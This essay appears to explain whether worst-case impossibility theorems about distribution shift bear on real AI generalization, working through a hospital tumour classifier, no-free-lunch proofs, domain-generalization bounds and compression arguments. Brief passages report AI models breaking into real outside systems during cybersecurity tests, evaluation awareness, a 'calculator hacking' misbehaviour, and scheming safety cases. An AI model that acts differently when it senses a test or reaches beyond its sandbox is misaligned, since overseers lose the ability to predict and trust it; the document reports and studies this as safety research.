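# Whether worst-case impossibility theorems for distribution shift matter for real-world and advanced AI generalization

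## Distribution shift, guarantees and the two sides of the dispute

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, hospitals buy classifiers trained on other hospitals' slides, and people ask chatbots about events that happened after their training text was written. Some of these shifts take away much of a model's accuracy, while others barely affect it.

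Several impossibility theorems show, roughly, that no learning method can guarantee low error on data unlike its training data without an assumption about how the two are related. Researchers accept the proofs but disagree about whether the theorems matter. Some think they have little practical relevance, because real shifts have structure and modern models handle many of them well. Others think the theorems correctly show that every such success depends on an assumption, which should be stated and tested, especially when predicting what an AI system will do in a new situation.

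### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. One contains 455,954 patches, which are small square images from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The slides come from five hospitals and from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The classifier has to decide whether the middle of each patch contains tumour tissue. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue, and earlier work cited in *WILDS* suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation in similar datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a different hospital.

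Most of the vocabulary is easy to explain on this case. The *training distribution*, P, is the source of the training examples, here the three hospitals. The *target distribution*, Q, is the source of the cases the model meets in use, here the new hospital. Performance on cases that do not come from P is *out-of-distribution* performance. The *error* or *risk* of a model f on P is its expected loss, R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the input x (a patch) and the label y (tumour or no tumour) come from P and ℓ is a penalty for a bad answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the whole problem as one line:

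R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. Classical learning theory deals with the gap between a model's error on its training sample and R(f, P). It has nothing to offer about Δ.

In the tumour case Δ is large. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a standard image network trained on patches from three hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two hospitals not used in training. Random guessing would get 50%, since the dataset has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

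The kind of change between P and Q matters as much as the drop in accuracy. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a different dye changes a tumour's colour but not whether it is a tumour. Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model from before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The question is the same, but the correct answer has changed. Zhao warns that people often name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. If we describe the move to a new hospital as covariate shift, we still need to check that its pathologists draw the edge of a tumour where the old ones did.

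The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. A new hospital's images stay inside the training support if it just sends more of a kind of tissue that the training hospitals also sent, but fall outside it if its scanner produces images that none of the training hospitals could have produced. The training data carry no information about labels outside the support, and the simplest impossibility theorem follows directly. Two possible target hospitals could agree with the training data inside the support and give opposite labels outside it. The learner sees the same training data in both cases and so produces the same model, which must be wrong outside the support for at least one of them.

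A *domain* is a source of data whose examples resemble one another, such as a hospital, a wildlife camera or a user. *Domain generalization* means training a model on several domains so that it does well on one it has never seen. The obvious approach is *empirical risk minimization*, the standard training method, which pools all the training data and minimizes the average error.

Many rules may fit the training data equally well, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of them to another. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 4. Suppose the training examples are 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table that stores these three answers has zero training error, and so does the rule for addition. Only the addition rule gives the right answer, 1, for the unseen pair 2+4, but nothing in the three examples favours it over the table.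 Similarly, a classifier that uses the shape of cells and one that uses the colour of the stain might do equally well at the training hospitals, if colour and diagnosis happen to go together there.

Developers first train a *pretrained model*, often called a "foundation model", on very broad data and then apply or adapt it to particular tasks. One can think of its training distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources. This makes fewer targets unfamiliar, but it also makes it harder to say which targets the mixture covers because, as Zhao points out, the mixture is usually opaque.

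### An agent that leaves the simulation

The other case is a language-model agent, a language model that calls tools to do things such as search files, run code or send email. Developers test it in simulations, where mistakes do little harm, and then connect it to real tools.

Distribution shift for tool-using agents involves much more than changes in how the inputs look. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds 22 kinds of fault, each based on a documented failure, to 199 clean tool-use tasks. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5%, so a test that varied only the wording of requests would have made these agents look robust. Misleading information about the tools lowered accuracy by roughly 40%, and runtime errors such as timeouts by roughly 30%. The 21 models were small by current standards, so the size of these drops may not carry over to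 today's best agents. The unevenness across kinds of fault seems more likely to persist.

Something close to this has already happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. The company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

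An agent can also be harder to test than the tumour classifier, because a simulated office may contain signs that it is simulated, whereas a slide looks the same whether or not anyone is grading the answer. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model's behaviour depends on such signs. When a model has it, being in a test is one of the differences between the tested cases and the real ones.

### "It has worked", "it will probably work", "it is guaranteed to work"

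Someone who announces that a model generalizes may mean any of these, and a good deal of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

The claim that a model has worked describes its past results. The tumour classifier labelled 96.6% of 33,560 held-out patches correctly, and that remains true however it performs at the next hospital.

A *guarantee* is a proved bound on error that holds for every case the stated assumptions allow. The same record can support one if we assume that the 33,560 patches are independent draws from the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the classifier's true accuracy on that distribution within about 0.75 percentage points of the measured figure, with 95% confidence. The independence assumption is not quite true, because the patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The guarantee also applies only to P, so the 67.3% at the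 new hospital does not contradict it. A guarantee for the new hospital would need a further assumption about how Q relates to P.

Simulating a model's deployment can usefully forecast how often it will misbehave, but it can't guarantee how it will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they counted again in real traffic. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and the two correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But one kind of misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, was 21 times as common as forecast (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). For the newest model,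 simply assuming the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well overall, though the simulation did better on most of the behaviours whose rates really changed.

How much the difference matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure, all from the target distribution.

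The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees about performance under distribution shift unless we make assumptions about the new setting. They don't affect records of how systems have already performed. A forecast also requires an assumption about the new setting, but it only has to assume that bad surprises are rare, not that they are impossible.

### What makes an assumption useful

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) calls out-of-distribution generalization "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand" and describes research on it as a quest for good assumptions. He sets two criteria for a good assumption. It must approximately hold in real problems of interest, which rules out assumptions that are too strong. Where it does hold, some suitable algorithm must be able to use it to generalize better, which rules out assumptions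 that are too weak.

The tumour case illustrates both failures. The assumption that the new hospital's slides come from the same distribution as the old ones would solve the whole problem, but it is false. The assumption that the slides show human tissue is true but hardly helps. Assuming that the hospitals differ mainly in staining and scanning looks more promising, because it may be roughly right and it suggests a remedy, such as varying the colours artificially during training.

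Zhao extends the point to pretrained models, concluding that low risk on the training domains does not always imply low risk on a new distribution, however broad the pretraining. People still disagree about how much work this leaves for anyone who builds or buys a model.

### The two positions

On the first position, the theorems are correct but rest on assumptions that don't match the real world. Their proofs allow any labels outside the training data, so they treat a hospital where healthy tissue counts as tumour the same as one that uses a different dye (one version of the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all such possibilities with equal weight). Real shifts have causes, such as a new scanner or a new group of users, that leave most of the problem unchanged. Failures also get more attention than they deserve. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that cause large drops in accuracy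 and set aside real ones that did not, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and the sentiment of reviews across users and years. Pretraining has meanwhile widened the training distribution so far that few targets are wholly new. A limit that applies equally to every possible learner gives no reason to distrust one model more than another, so it cannot guide a decision, but measurement can. If forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues prove roughly right and improve with practice, then no one needs the guarantee that has always been missing.

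On the second position, the theorems show that every success depends on an assumption about how new data relate to old. If a classifier does well at a new hospital, that hospital must have something in common with the old ones, and until someone identifies what it is, nobody can tell when it will stop holding. A good record is not enough, since the 96.6% result did not predict the 67.3% one. Pretraining changes the assumption without removing it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a study by Kömen and colleagues, which examined 20 pretrained pathology models and found none fully robust to differences between medical centres. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that the traces of a hospital in such models carry through to the prediction for a whole slide. The concern is greater for agents. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026)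 proves that testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk in deployment when behaviour depends on conditions that are rare in testing and common afterwards. The result requires only that tests differ from deployment in some consistent way, not that the environment is adversarial. Stating the assumption also makes it possible to test, because a laboratory can check whether two hospitals differ mainly in their stains but cannot check a claim as broad as "the model generalizes".

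### The checks

Anyone who has to judge a claim that a model will generalize can take the questions in this order:

1. Over which problems does the theorem in question take its worst case or its average?
2. Do real problems resemble the theorem's hard cases?
3. Does the evidence settle how the model behaves outside the tested range, or do several hypotheses fit it equally well?
4. How have pretrained models actually done on natural shifts?

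The practical questions come next: what anyone can guarantee without labels from the new setting, how far one can predict an AI system's behaviour in untested situations, and when to plan for the worst case.

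## First check: what the theorem takes its worst case or average over

People use the name "impossibility theorem" for claims of very different strength. Some concern an average over every conceivable problem, others concern one problem built to defeat one learner, and a few only set a minimum on how much data a learner needs. The quantifiers, meaning the words "every" and "some" and the order in which they come, help show which kind of claim a theorem makes. "For every learner, there is some problem on which it fails" is much weaker than "there is some problem on which every learner fails", because it allows the problem to be different for each learner. Most impossibility theorems about learning have the weaker form.

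### A proof by counting

Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, each with a correct label of yes or no. A rule assigns a label to each input, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. A learner sees the correct labels of six inputs and has to predict the other four.

A rule that fits all six labels can label the four unseen inputs in any way, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit. For any one unseen input, 8 of these rules label it yes and 8 label it no, because the other three unseen inputs can be labelled in 2^3 = 8 ways in either case. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either answer.

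Let the learner make any four predictions, such as yes, yes, no, yes. Exactly one of the 16 rules agrees with all four. Four rules disagree with one prediction, six with two, four with three, and one with all four. The total number of errors over the 16 rules is

(1 × 0) + (4 × 1) + (6 × 2) + (4 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 32

which is two errors per rule, or 50%. Other predictions would change which rules fall into which group, but the groups would keep their sizes. A careful statistical method therefore has the same average error on the unseen inputs as a learner that always answers no.

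The argument also works for numbers other than ten and six, because with u unseen inputs, 2^u rules fit the data and half of them label any given unseen input "yes". But the result depends on scoring only the unseen inputs. If the score counted all ten, a learner that remembered the six labels would average 80% correct (six, plus two of the other four), while one that ignored them would average 50%.

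Every learner also has a worst case among the 16 rules, the one under which all four of its predictions are wrong. A learner that made the opposite predictions would get all four right under that rule, so the rule isn't hard in itself.

### The uniform average and the textbook version

David Wolpert proved the general form of the averaging result in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If we average uniformly over all possible relations between input and label, every learner, however absurd, has the same expected error rate on inputs outside its training set. For example, cross-validation, which tests several methods on held-out data and keeps the best, does no better on this average than a procedure that keeps the worst. The result also applies to methods that learn from past problems which learner to trust.

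All of this depends on the uniform weights. Suppose that, in the ten-input example, one of the 16 surviving rules has probability 1/2 and the other 15 have probability 1/30 each. A learner that predicts the favoured rule's labels makes no errors half the time. The other 15 rules' labels differ from its predictions in a total of 32 cases, so its expected number of errors is 32/30, or about 27% of the four predictions. A learner that predicts the opposite labels has an expected error of about 73%, so the two learners no longer tie.

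The worst case hasn't changed, though, because the opposite rule is now less probable but still permitted. If it is true, the learner that bets on the favoured rule still gets everything wrong. We can improve the worst case only by excluding rules, not by giving them less weight. So the objection that real problems are not spread uniformly over all conceivable ones is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem, but not to the worst-case theorems.

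Textbooks usually give a worst-case version. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) covers any learner that predicts yes/no labels and trains on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof uses the count again, with m training examples and 2m equally likely inputs, so at least half the inputs go unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner errs on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. Its expected error must be at least this average on some labelling, and a standard inequality turns that 1/4 into the 1/7 and the 1/8. A different learner that always outputs that labelling would make no errors on it. The theorem therefore rules out a universal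 learner but doesn't identify any task that all learners fail.

This theorem also doesn't involve distribution shift, since the training and test cases come from the same distribution. The learner fails because it has too few examples for the number of rules permitted, so the remedy is to permit fewer rules. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The class of all rules on ten inputs has VC dimension 10. The class "yes above some threshold, no below it" has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it labels a lower number yes and a higher one no. If the VC dimension is finite, enough training examples guarantee an error close to that of the best rule in the class, but only on the training distribution. People who cite "the no-free-lunch theorem" against a claim about a new hospital often mean a different theorem,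 in which the target distribution differs from the training distribution.

### Targets outside the training support

Theorems about shift often assume the learner has unlimited training data, so that any remaining failure must come from the shift. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) makes this assumption to study representations. A *representation* is a recoding of the input that a simpler predictor uses, such as the features a network computes from a patch of tissue. A constant representation recodes every input identically, so the predictor can give only one answer.

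Suppose a method chooses a representation using only the training distribution. Ruan and colleagues prove that, under minor conditions, if this representation beats a constant one on some target wholly outside the training support, it does strictly worse than a constant one on infinitely many targets.

The tumour classifier illustrates the construction. Suppose most training patches are healthy, so the constant predictor always outputs "healthy". If the learned representation beats it at some new hospital, the trained predictor must classify at least one unfamiliar patch as a tumour. At another hospital, 99% of the patches could be copies of that patch, all of them healthy, while the other 1% resemble the training patches. The trained predictor would be wrong at least 99% of the time there, and the constant predictor at most 1% of the time. Covariate shift allows this hospital, because the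 patch has no training label for "healthy" to contradict.

The theorem shows that there are infinitely many targets on which the representation hurts, but not how common they are. If the representation is deterministic, any share below 50% would work in place of the 1%, and each choice counts as another target. Slightly changing how often each of the good hospital's patches occurs likewise gives infinitely many targets on which the representation helps. The theorem does rule out any guarantee that a representation learned from the training hospitals alone will never do worse than no representation.

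Ruan and colleagues also prove that an assumption about representations avoids this impossibility. If a representation keeps the information needed for the label, and every domain produces the same set of representations, then a predictor trained on one domain does as well on any other domain as a predictor trained on that other domain. Images from a new scanner may lie outside the support of the training images while their representations lie inside the support of the training representations. But finding such a representation takes some knowledge of the target. Ruan and colleagues suggest using text. A photograph and a sketch of a dog look different, but people describe them in similar words, so a model that learns to match images to descriptions will tend to represent the two alike. This works only if the descriptions preserve the label, so a caption such as "microscope slide of a lymph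 node" would not help a model find tumours.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) proves an impossibility result for predicting numbers, where errors can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a company has measured patients' responses to drug doses between 0 and 10 mg and wants to predict the response at 12 mg. The response is a function f of the dose, plus noise, and hidden factors may influence both the dose and the response. A shift is an *intervention*, a change in how the doses are determined.

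Suppose f can be any continuous function and the interventions reach beyond the training support. Then for every prediction function and every number c, however large, there is a model of the situation that produces exactly the same training data but in which the prediction function's worst-case squared error exceeds the best attainable by at least c. This holds even if the data determine f perfectly between 0 and 10 mg, because a continuous curve can follow the data up to 10 mg and still take any value at 12 mg.

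We can avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the values of f inside the support determine it everywhere. For example, we might assume that f continues in a straight line beyond the last observed dose. If the data also determine f inside the support and the interventions are of a suitable kind, exact generalization is possible however far the new doses are from the old ones.

That is a lot to assume, and Christiansen and colleagues also offer a milder option, a limit K on how steep f can be. Two curves that agree at 10 mg and have slopes of at most K can differ by at most 2Kδ at a dose δ mg higher. If the interventions set the dose independently of the hidden factors, the excess squared error is therefore at most 4K²δ². With a slope of at most 0.5 units per mg, the bound is 4 at 12 mg, where the prediction could be off by 2 units on top of the noise, and 100 at 20 mg, where it could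 be off by 10. This assumption seems more useful in practice, because a pharmacologist can argue about the value of K, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the dose moves away from the data.

The permitted set of shifts needs as much attention as the permitted set of functions. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalization can fail even when f is a straight line whose slope can be determined from the training data, if the shift changes how the input is related to a hidden cause. For example, assuming a straight line allows predictions at unfamiliar doses, but those predictions can still fail if doctors start choosing the dose based on an unrecorded symptom.

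### Too few domains

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound on how many training domains, such as hospitals, a developer could need. In the worst case, to get within ε of the best possible error, any learner needs a number of domains that grows at least as fast as some power of 1/ε, even with unlimited data from each domain.

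In the hard case, all the domains share the same inputs, but each draws its labels at random, with a bias. For example, a patch might count as tumour at 52% of hospitals and as healthy at the other 48%. The learner has to find the majority label. However many patches one hospital sends, it reveals only its own label, so each hospital is like a single toss of a slightly biased coin. Detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so a bias of two percentage points takes a couple of thousand hospitals, and the tumour classifier had only three.

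But this hard case involves concept shift, since the same patch has different correct labels at different hospitals. That can happen with borderline tissue, on which pathologists disagree, but it doesn't describe most patches well. If labels are the same at every hospital, the bound disappears, because the domains share their inputs and unlimited data from one of them would reveal every label.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a classifier had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured the digits red or green, with a link between colour and label that varied across domains. In the target domain colour carried no information, so the highest possible expected accuracy was 75%. Standard training reached 67.0% with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192. These results fit the theorem but are weak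 evidence for it, because the training domains were spread evenly around the target and the misleading colours tended to cancel out as the number of domains grew. A target at the edge of the range would have been a harder test.

What if labels do stay the same, but each domain may have its own inputs? Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, analyse this case. New domains come from the same source as the training domains, which they call the environment E, much as if someone drew hospitals at random from a national list. The risk L_E(f) is a model's error averaged over all the domains that E could produce. They then study the *minimax excess risk*,

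inf_A sup_E { expected L_E(A(S)) − L_E(f\*) }

where A is a learning algorithm, S is its training data and f\* is the best model in the class for that environment. "Inf" and "sup" mean, roughly, the lowest and the highest attainable value. The formula describes a game. A designer picks an algorithm to make the excess error small, and an opponent who knows the algorithm then picks the environment that makes it large. The order matters a great deal. If the opponent had to move first, the designer could look at the environment and choose an algorithm that always outputs f\*, and the excess would be zero. So a large minimax risk doesn't mean that there is an environment nobody could handle. It means that nobody can prepare for all of them at once.

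With n domains and m examples from each, the excess risk of standard training shrinks at the rate 1/√(mn) + 1/√n for typical classes of models. Gouk and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Ignoring constants, three hospitals with 100,000 patches each give a first term of about 0.002 and a second of about 0.58. More patches from the same hospitals would hardly help, and halving the second term would take twelve hospitals.

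This impossibility theorem includes the positive result that standard training approaches the best model in the class as the number of domains grows. It rules out a general-purpose method that substantially improves on standard training across all problems with covariate shift. It leaves open whether a specialized method does better on hospitals or another particular family of problems.

The hard case is again unlike real hospital data, because each domain consists of a single input repeated m times and so is worth only one example. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that the worst problem in such a large set may be one that nobody cares about, and they repeat the analysis for smaller sets. In one of these, all domains have the same support, and no input is more than ρ times as probable in one domain as in another. The 1/√n term then disappears, leaving a term that shrinks with the total number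 of examples, plus (ρ − 1) times the training error. If the training error is zero, a large enough sample from a single hospital would be sufficient. If ρ = 5 and the training error is 2%, the second term alone allows 8 percentage points of extra error. The assumption removes the need for many domains, but when the model can fit the training data well, standard training still has the best possible rate in this setting and so remains hard to beat.

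An average over domains can also hide complete failure on some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% across hospitals could mean no errors at three quarters of them and only errors at the rest. They therefore ask for a model whose error stays below a threshold, such as 30%, on all but a small fraction of new domains. They assume that some rule in the class has an error below the threshold by a margin on every domain, and that new domains come from the same source as the training domains.

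Under these assumptions, the number of domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. Three hospitals can be divided in eight ways into those where a rule works and those where it fails. If the class contains a rule for each of the eight divisions, we can't infer from a rule's success at some of these hospitals whether it works at the others. The dimension is the size of the largest set of domains for which the class contains a rule for every such division. If the class has finite VC dimension, this dimension is also finite, so a finite number of domains is enough. The guarantee covers a hospital drawn at random from the same source. It doesn't cover a particular hospital that someone has in mind, such as a clinic that asks for the model because its patients are unusual.

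The papers behind the three lower bounds each offer an explanation for a 2021 finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who compared many specialized methods and found that none reliably beat standard training. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the methods knew too little about the target, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of training domains, and Gouk and colleagues think that the optimality of standard training may be part of the reason. Each explanation is possible, but the finding can't confirm any of them by itself, because a worst-case theorem predicts the result on a particular benchmark only if the benchmark resembles the theorem's hard case.

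### A guarantee relative to the evidence

All of these escapes add an assumption about how the target relates to the training data. It is also possible to add none and promise less. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider diagnostic tools that large research hospitals have developed and that remote clinics would like to use. They begin with a simple impossibility. If all the observed populations are identical and the new one is very different, no amount of data from the observed ones will guarantee a low error on the new one. (Unlabelled data from the new population would not be enough to repair this in general, as Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*.)

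They then change the goal. A rule in the class survives if its error is at most β at every observed hospital. The learned model must do at least as well at the new clinic as the worst surviving rule, to within a small ε. This guarantee holds for every possible target, even one an adversary chooses. In the ten-input example it is worthless, because all 16 rules survive and the worst of them gets every unseen input wrong. In the tumour example, if the cell-shape rule and the stain-colour rule both survive, the model is guaranteed only to do about as well as the stain-colour rule at the new hospital.

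This is also why it matters which hospitals the data comes from. Data from a tenth hospital that uses a different dye rules out the stain rule and so strengthens the guarantee, whereas data from one that uses the same dye as the other nine rules out almost nothing.

Keeping only the rules that work at every hospital requires, in the worst case, a number of training examples proportional to the number of hospitals times the VC dimension. If the rules we keep may fail at a fraction γ of the hospitals, 1/γ replaces the number of hospitals in that product. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, we need roughly a tenth as many examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. But we also keep more rules, so the worst of them may be worse.

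Dwork and colleagues also prove that a labelled sample from the new clinic doesn't reduce the amount of training data needed in the worst case until the sample is large enough to train a model by itself. A clinic still has reason to label a few hundred cases, because the result is about training, and a sample much too small to train a model can still show that a model is bad.

The table sets out each result with the case that makes it true and the assumption that removes it.

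| Result | Quantifier | Hard case | Assumption that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpert: all learners tie on unseen inputs | Uniform average over all relations between input and label | None in particular, since all relations count equally | Weights that make some labels of unseen inputs more probable than others |
| Textbook no-free-lunch theorem | For every learner, some distribution, with no shift | Arbitrary labels on at least twice as many inputs as training examples | The true rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension |
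| Ruan and colleagues: a helpful representation can do worse than a constant | For every representation that helps on one target outside the support, infinitely many other targets | Almost all the weight on one unfamiliar input | Every domain produces the same set of representations, which keep the information about the label |
| Christiansen and colleagues: no extrapolation | For every prediction function and every size of error, some model that fits the training data | A curve that follows the data and then bends away | Values inside the support determine the function everywhere (a limit on its slope gives an approximate guarantee) |
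| Wang and colleagues: minimum number of domains | For every learner, some source of domains, even with unlimited data from each | Each domain draws its own labels for the same inputs | Labels stay the same across domains |
| Gouk and colleagues: no better rate than standard training | For every learner, some source of domains with covariate shift; error averaged over domains | Each domain is one input, repeated | For the need for many domains: shared support with bounded probability ratios, if training error is zero. For the tie with standard training: knowledge specific to the problem |
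| Dwork and colleagues: no absolute guarantee | For some sets of training domains, some target | Identical training domains and a very different target | Some stated relation between the populations |

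## Second check: whether real problems resemble the theorem's hard cases

The no-free-lunch theorems average over problems that are mostly unlike the ones people train models to solve. Wolpert's average counts every possible labelling equally, and with more than a handful of inputs, nearly all labellings follow no pattern. If nobody needs to learn such labellings, the average has no bearing on a hospital's choice of classifier. This is the strongest argument that the theorems don't matter in practice, and it can be made precise because mathematicians can measure how much pattern a labelling contains.

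### Almost all labellings have no pattern

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the string. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole record. When the string is a list of labels, the program also receives the inputs, so labels that follow a rule such as "yes if the last digit is 1" have low complexity even when the inputs are complicated.

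There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, but fewer than 2^91 programs of 90 bits or less. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. In general, the share of strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is below 2^(1−k). If we choose 1,000 yes/no labels by coin toss, the chance that some program at least 5% shorter than the labels outputs them is less than one in 500 trillion.

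Almost all the labellings in a uniform average are therefore ones that no program can compress. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. With high probability, no classifier can compress random labels by more bits than it takes to describe the classifier, apart from some small terms. A classifier with a 10,000-bit description could save at most about a hundredth of a bit per label on a million random labels, so it would do hardly better than guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one applies to nearly every random dataset individually and not only to the average. It also limits how well a classifier of a given size can fit even the training labels.

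### Real labels can be compressed

A trained classifier can be used to compress labels. Suppose two people have the same 300,000 tissue patches, half of them tumours, and one wants to send the other the labels. Sending them directly takes 300,000 bits. Now suppose the sender has a classifier that is right 96.6% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 96.6%. If the receiver has the classifier too, a standard coding method spends about 0.05 bits on each label it gets right and 4.9 bits on each one it gets wrong, or about 64,000 bits in total. But the sender first has to send the classifier, so this method uses fewer bits than sending the labels directly only if the classifier's description takes less than about 236,000 bits.

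An ordinary network has millions of parameters and would exceed that allowance many times over. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained only a small set of numbers that determine all the parameters, using between 250 and 2,000 for their tabular datasets. They rounded these numbers and counted everything a receiver would need, including about 2.5 kilobytes of code. For most of the tabular datasets, the total was well below the size of the labels sent directly. Labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, also compressed.

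They also compressed inputs with a general-purpose program, which reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed files grew to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so some of the savings came from patterns in the data's order rather than from a wasteful file format. If the reviews had been uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this far would be less than 10 to the power of minus 1.29 billion.

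That number only rejects the hypothesis that the data are uniformly random, which hardly anyone believed. Rejecting it isn't enough to show that one learner can outperform another, because some non-uniform weightings still leave all learners tied. In the ten-input example, weights that depend only on the labels of the six training inputs make every labelling of the other four equally likely.

Even weights that favour simple problems may help very little. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, gave simpler labellings a higher probability and showed that some learner then has an expected error below 50% on the unseen inputs. Their proof uses a single simple labelling, which assigns 1 to every input. The probability of this labelling stays above some fixed level however many inputs there are. A learner that answers 1 after seeing only 1s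 therefore gains a little accuracy from this case, and it can avoid losing that gain on other labellings. They call the result "extremely weak" because the expected error might be only slightly below 50%. To do much better, a learner must favour simple rules and the labels must be much simpler than random ones.

Public datasets are probably simpler than the problems people want to solve, because datasets on which no method works tend not to become popular. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like. Still, this selection is unlikely to explain all the patterns in tables, photographs, reviews and speech. It seems safe to conclude that many useful problems are far from random, though we can be less sure about any new problem.

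### Networks also favour simple patterns

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether this bias depends on a network's design being suited to its data. They took tables from unrelated fields, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image, with one column's value in each pixel. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images. Convolutional networks detect local patterns that may occur anywhere in an image, which suits photographs but not a table whose columns could be in any order.

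The networks still predicted the labels well. Once trained, they also had short descriptions, which gave a guaranteed upper limit on their error. That limit was close to the error measured on test data, so the networks' simplicity could account for most of their success. This is good evidence against the claim that every kind of data needs its own kind of learner, though a method specialized for tables might still do better than an image network.

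Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i runs from 0 to 3. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it using only addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability assigned by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, fell roughly exponentially as this length grew. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

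GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, before any training. They had each model produce 100,000 binary sequences of length 100, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated. The average was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, about 98.00 for untrained GPT-2 models, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The largest trained model had the lowest average.

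The untrained models' preference for repetition is statistically very clear because the samples are so large, but it amounts to less than half a percent. By this measure, nearly all of the trained models' preference comes from their training. Repetition is also only one kind of simplicity. The experiment supports the claim that networks have some bias towards simple patterns before they see any data, but it doesn't show that this initial bias is strong enough to explain why trained models generalize as well as they do.

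### What a short description guarantees

If a rule has a short description and makes few errors on the training examples, we can prove a bound on its error for new cases from the training distribution. If we fix one rule before seeing n independent examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, which we used earlier in the tumour example, the chance that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner picks its rule after seeing the data, so we need a bound that holds for all rules at once.

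We can get one by dividing a total allowed chance of failure, δ, among the rules. A rule with a K-bit description gets a share of δ × 2^(−K), so simpler rules get larger shares. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another, much as no telephone number can be the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

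true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

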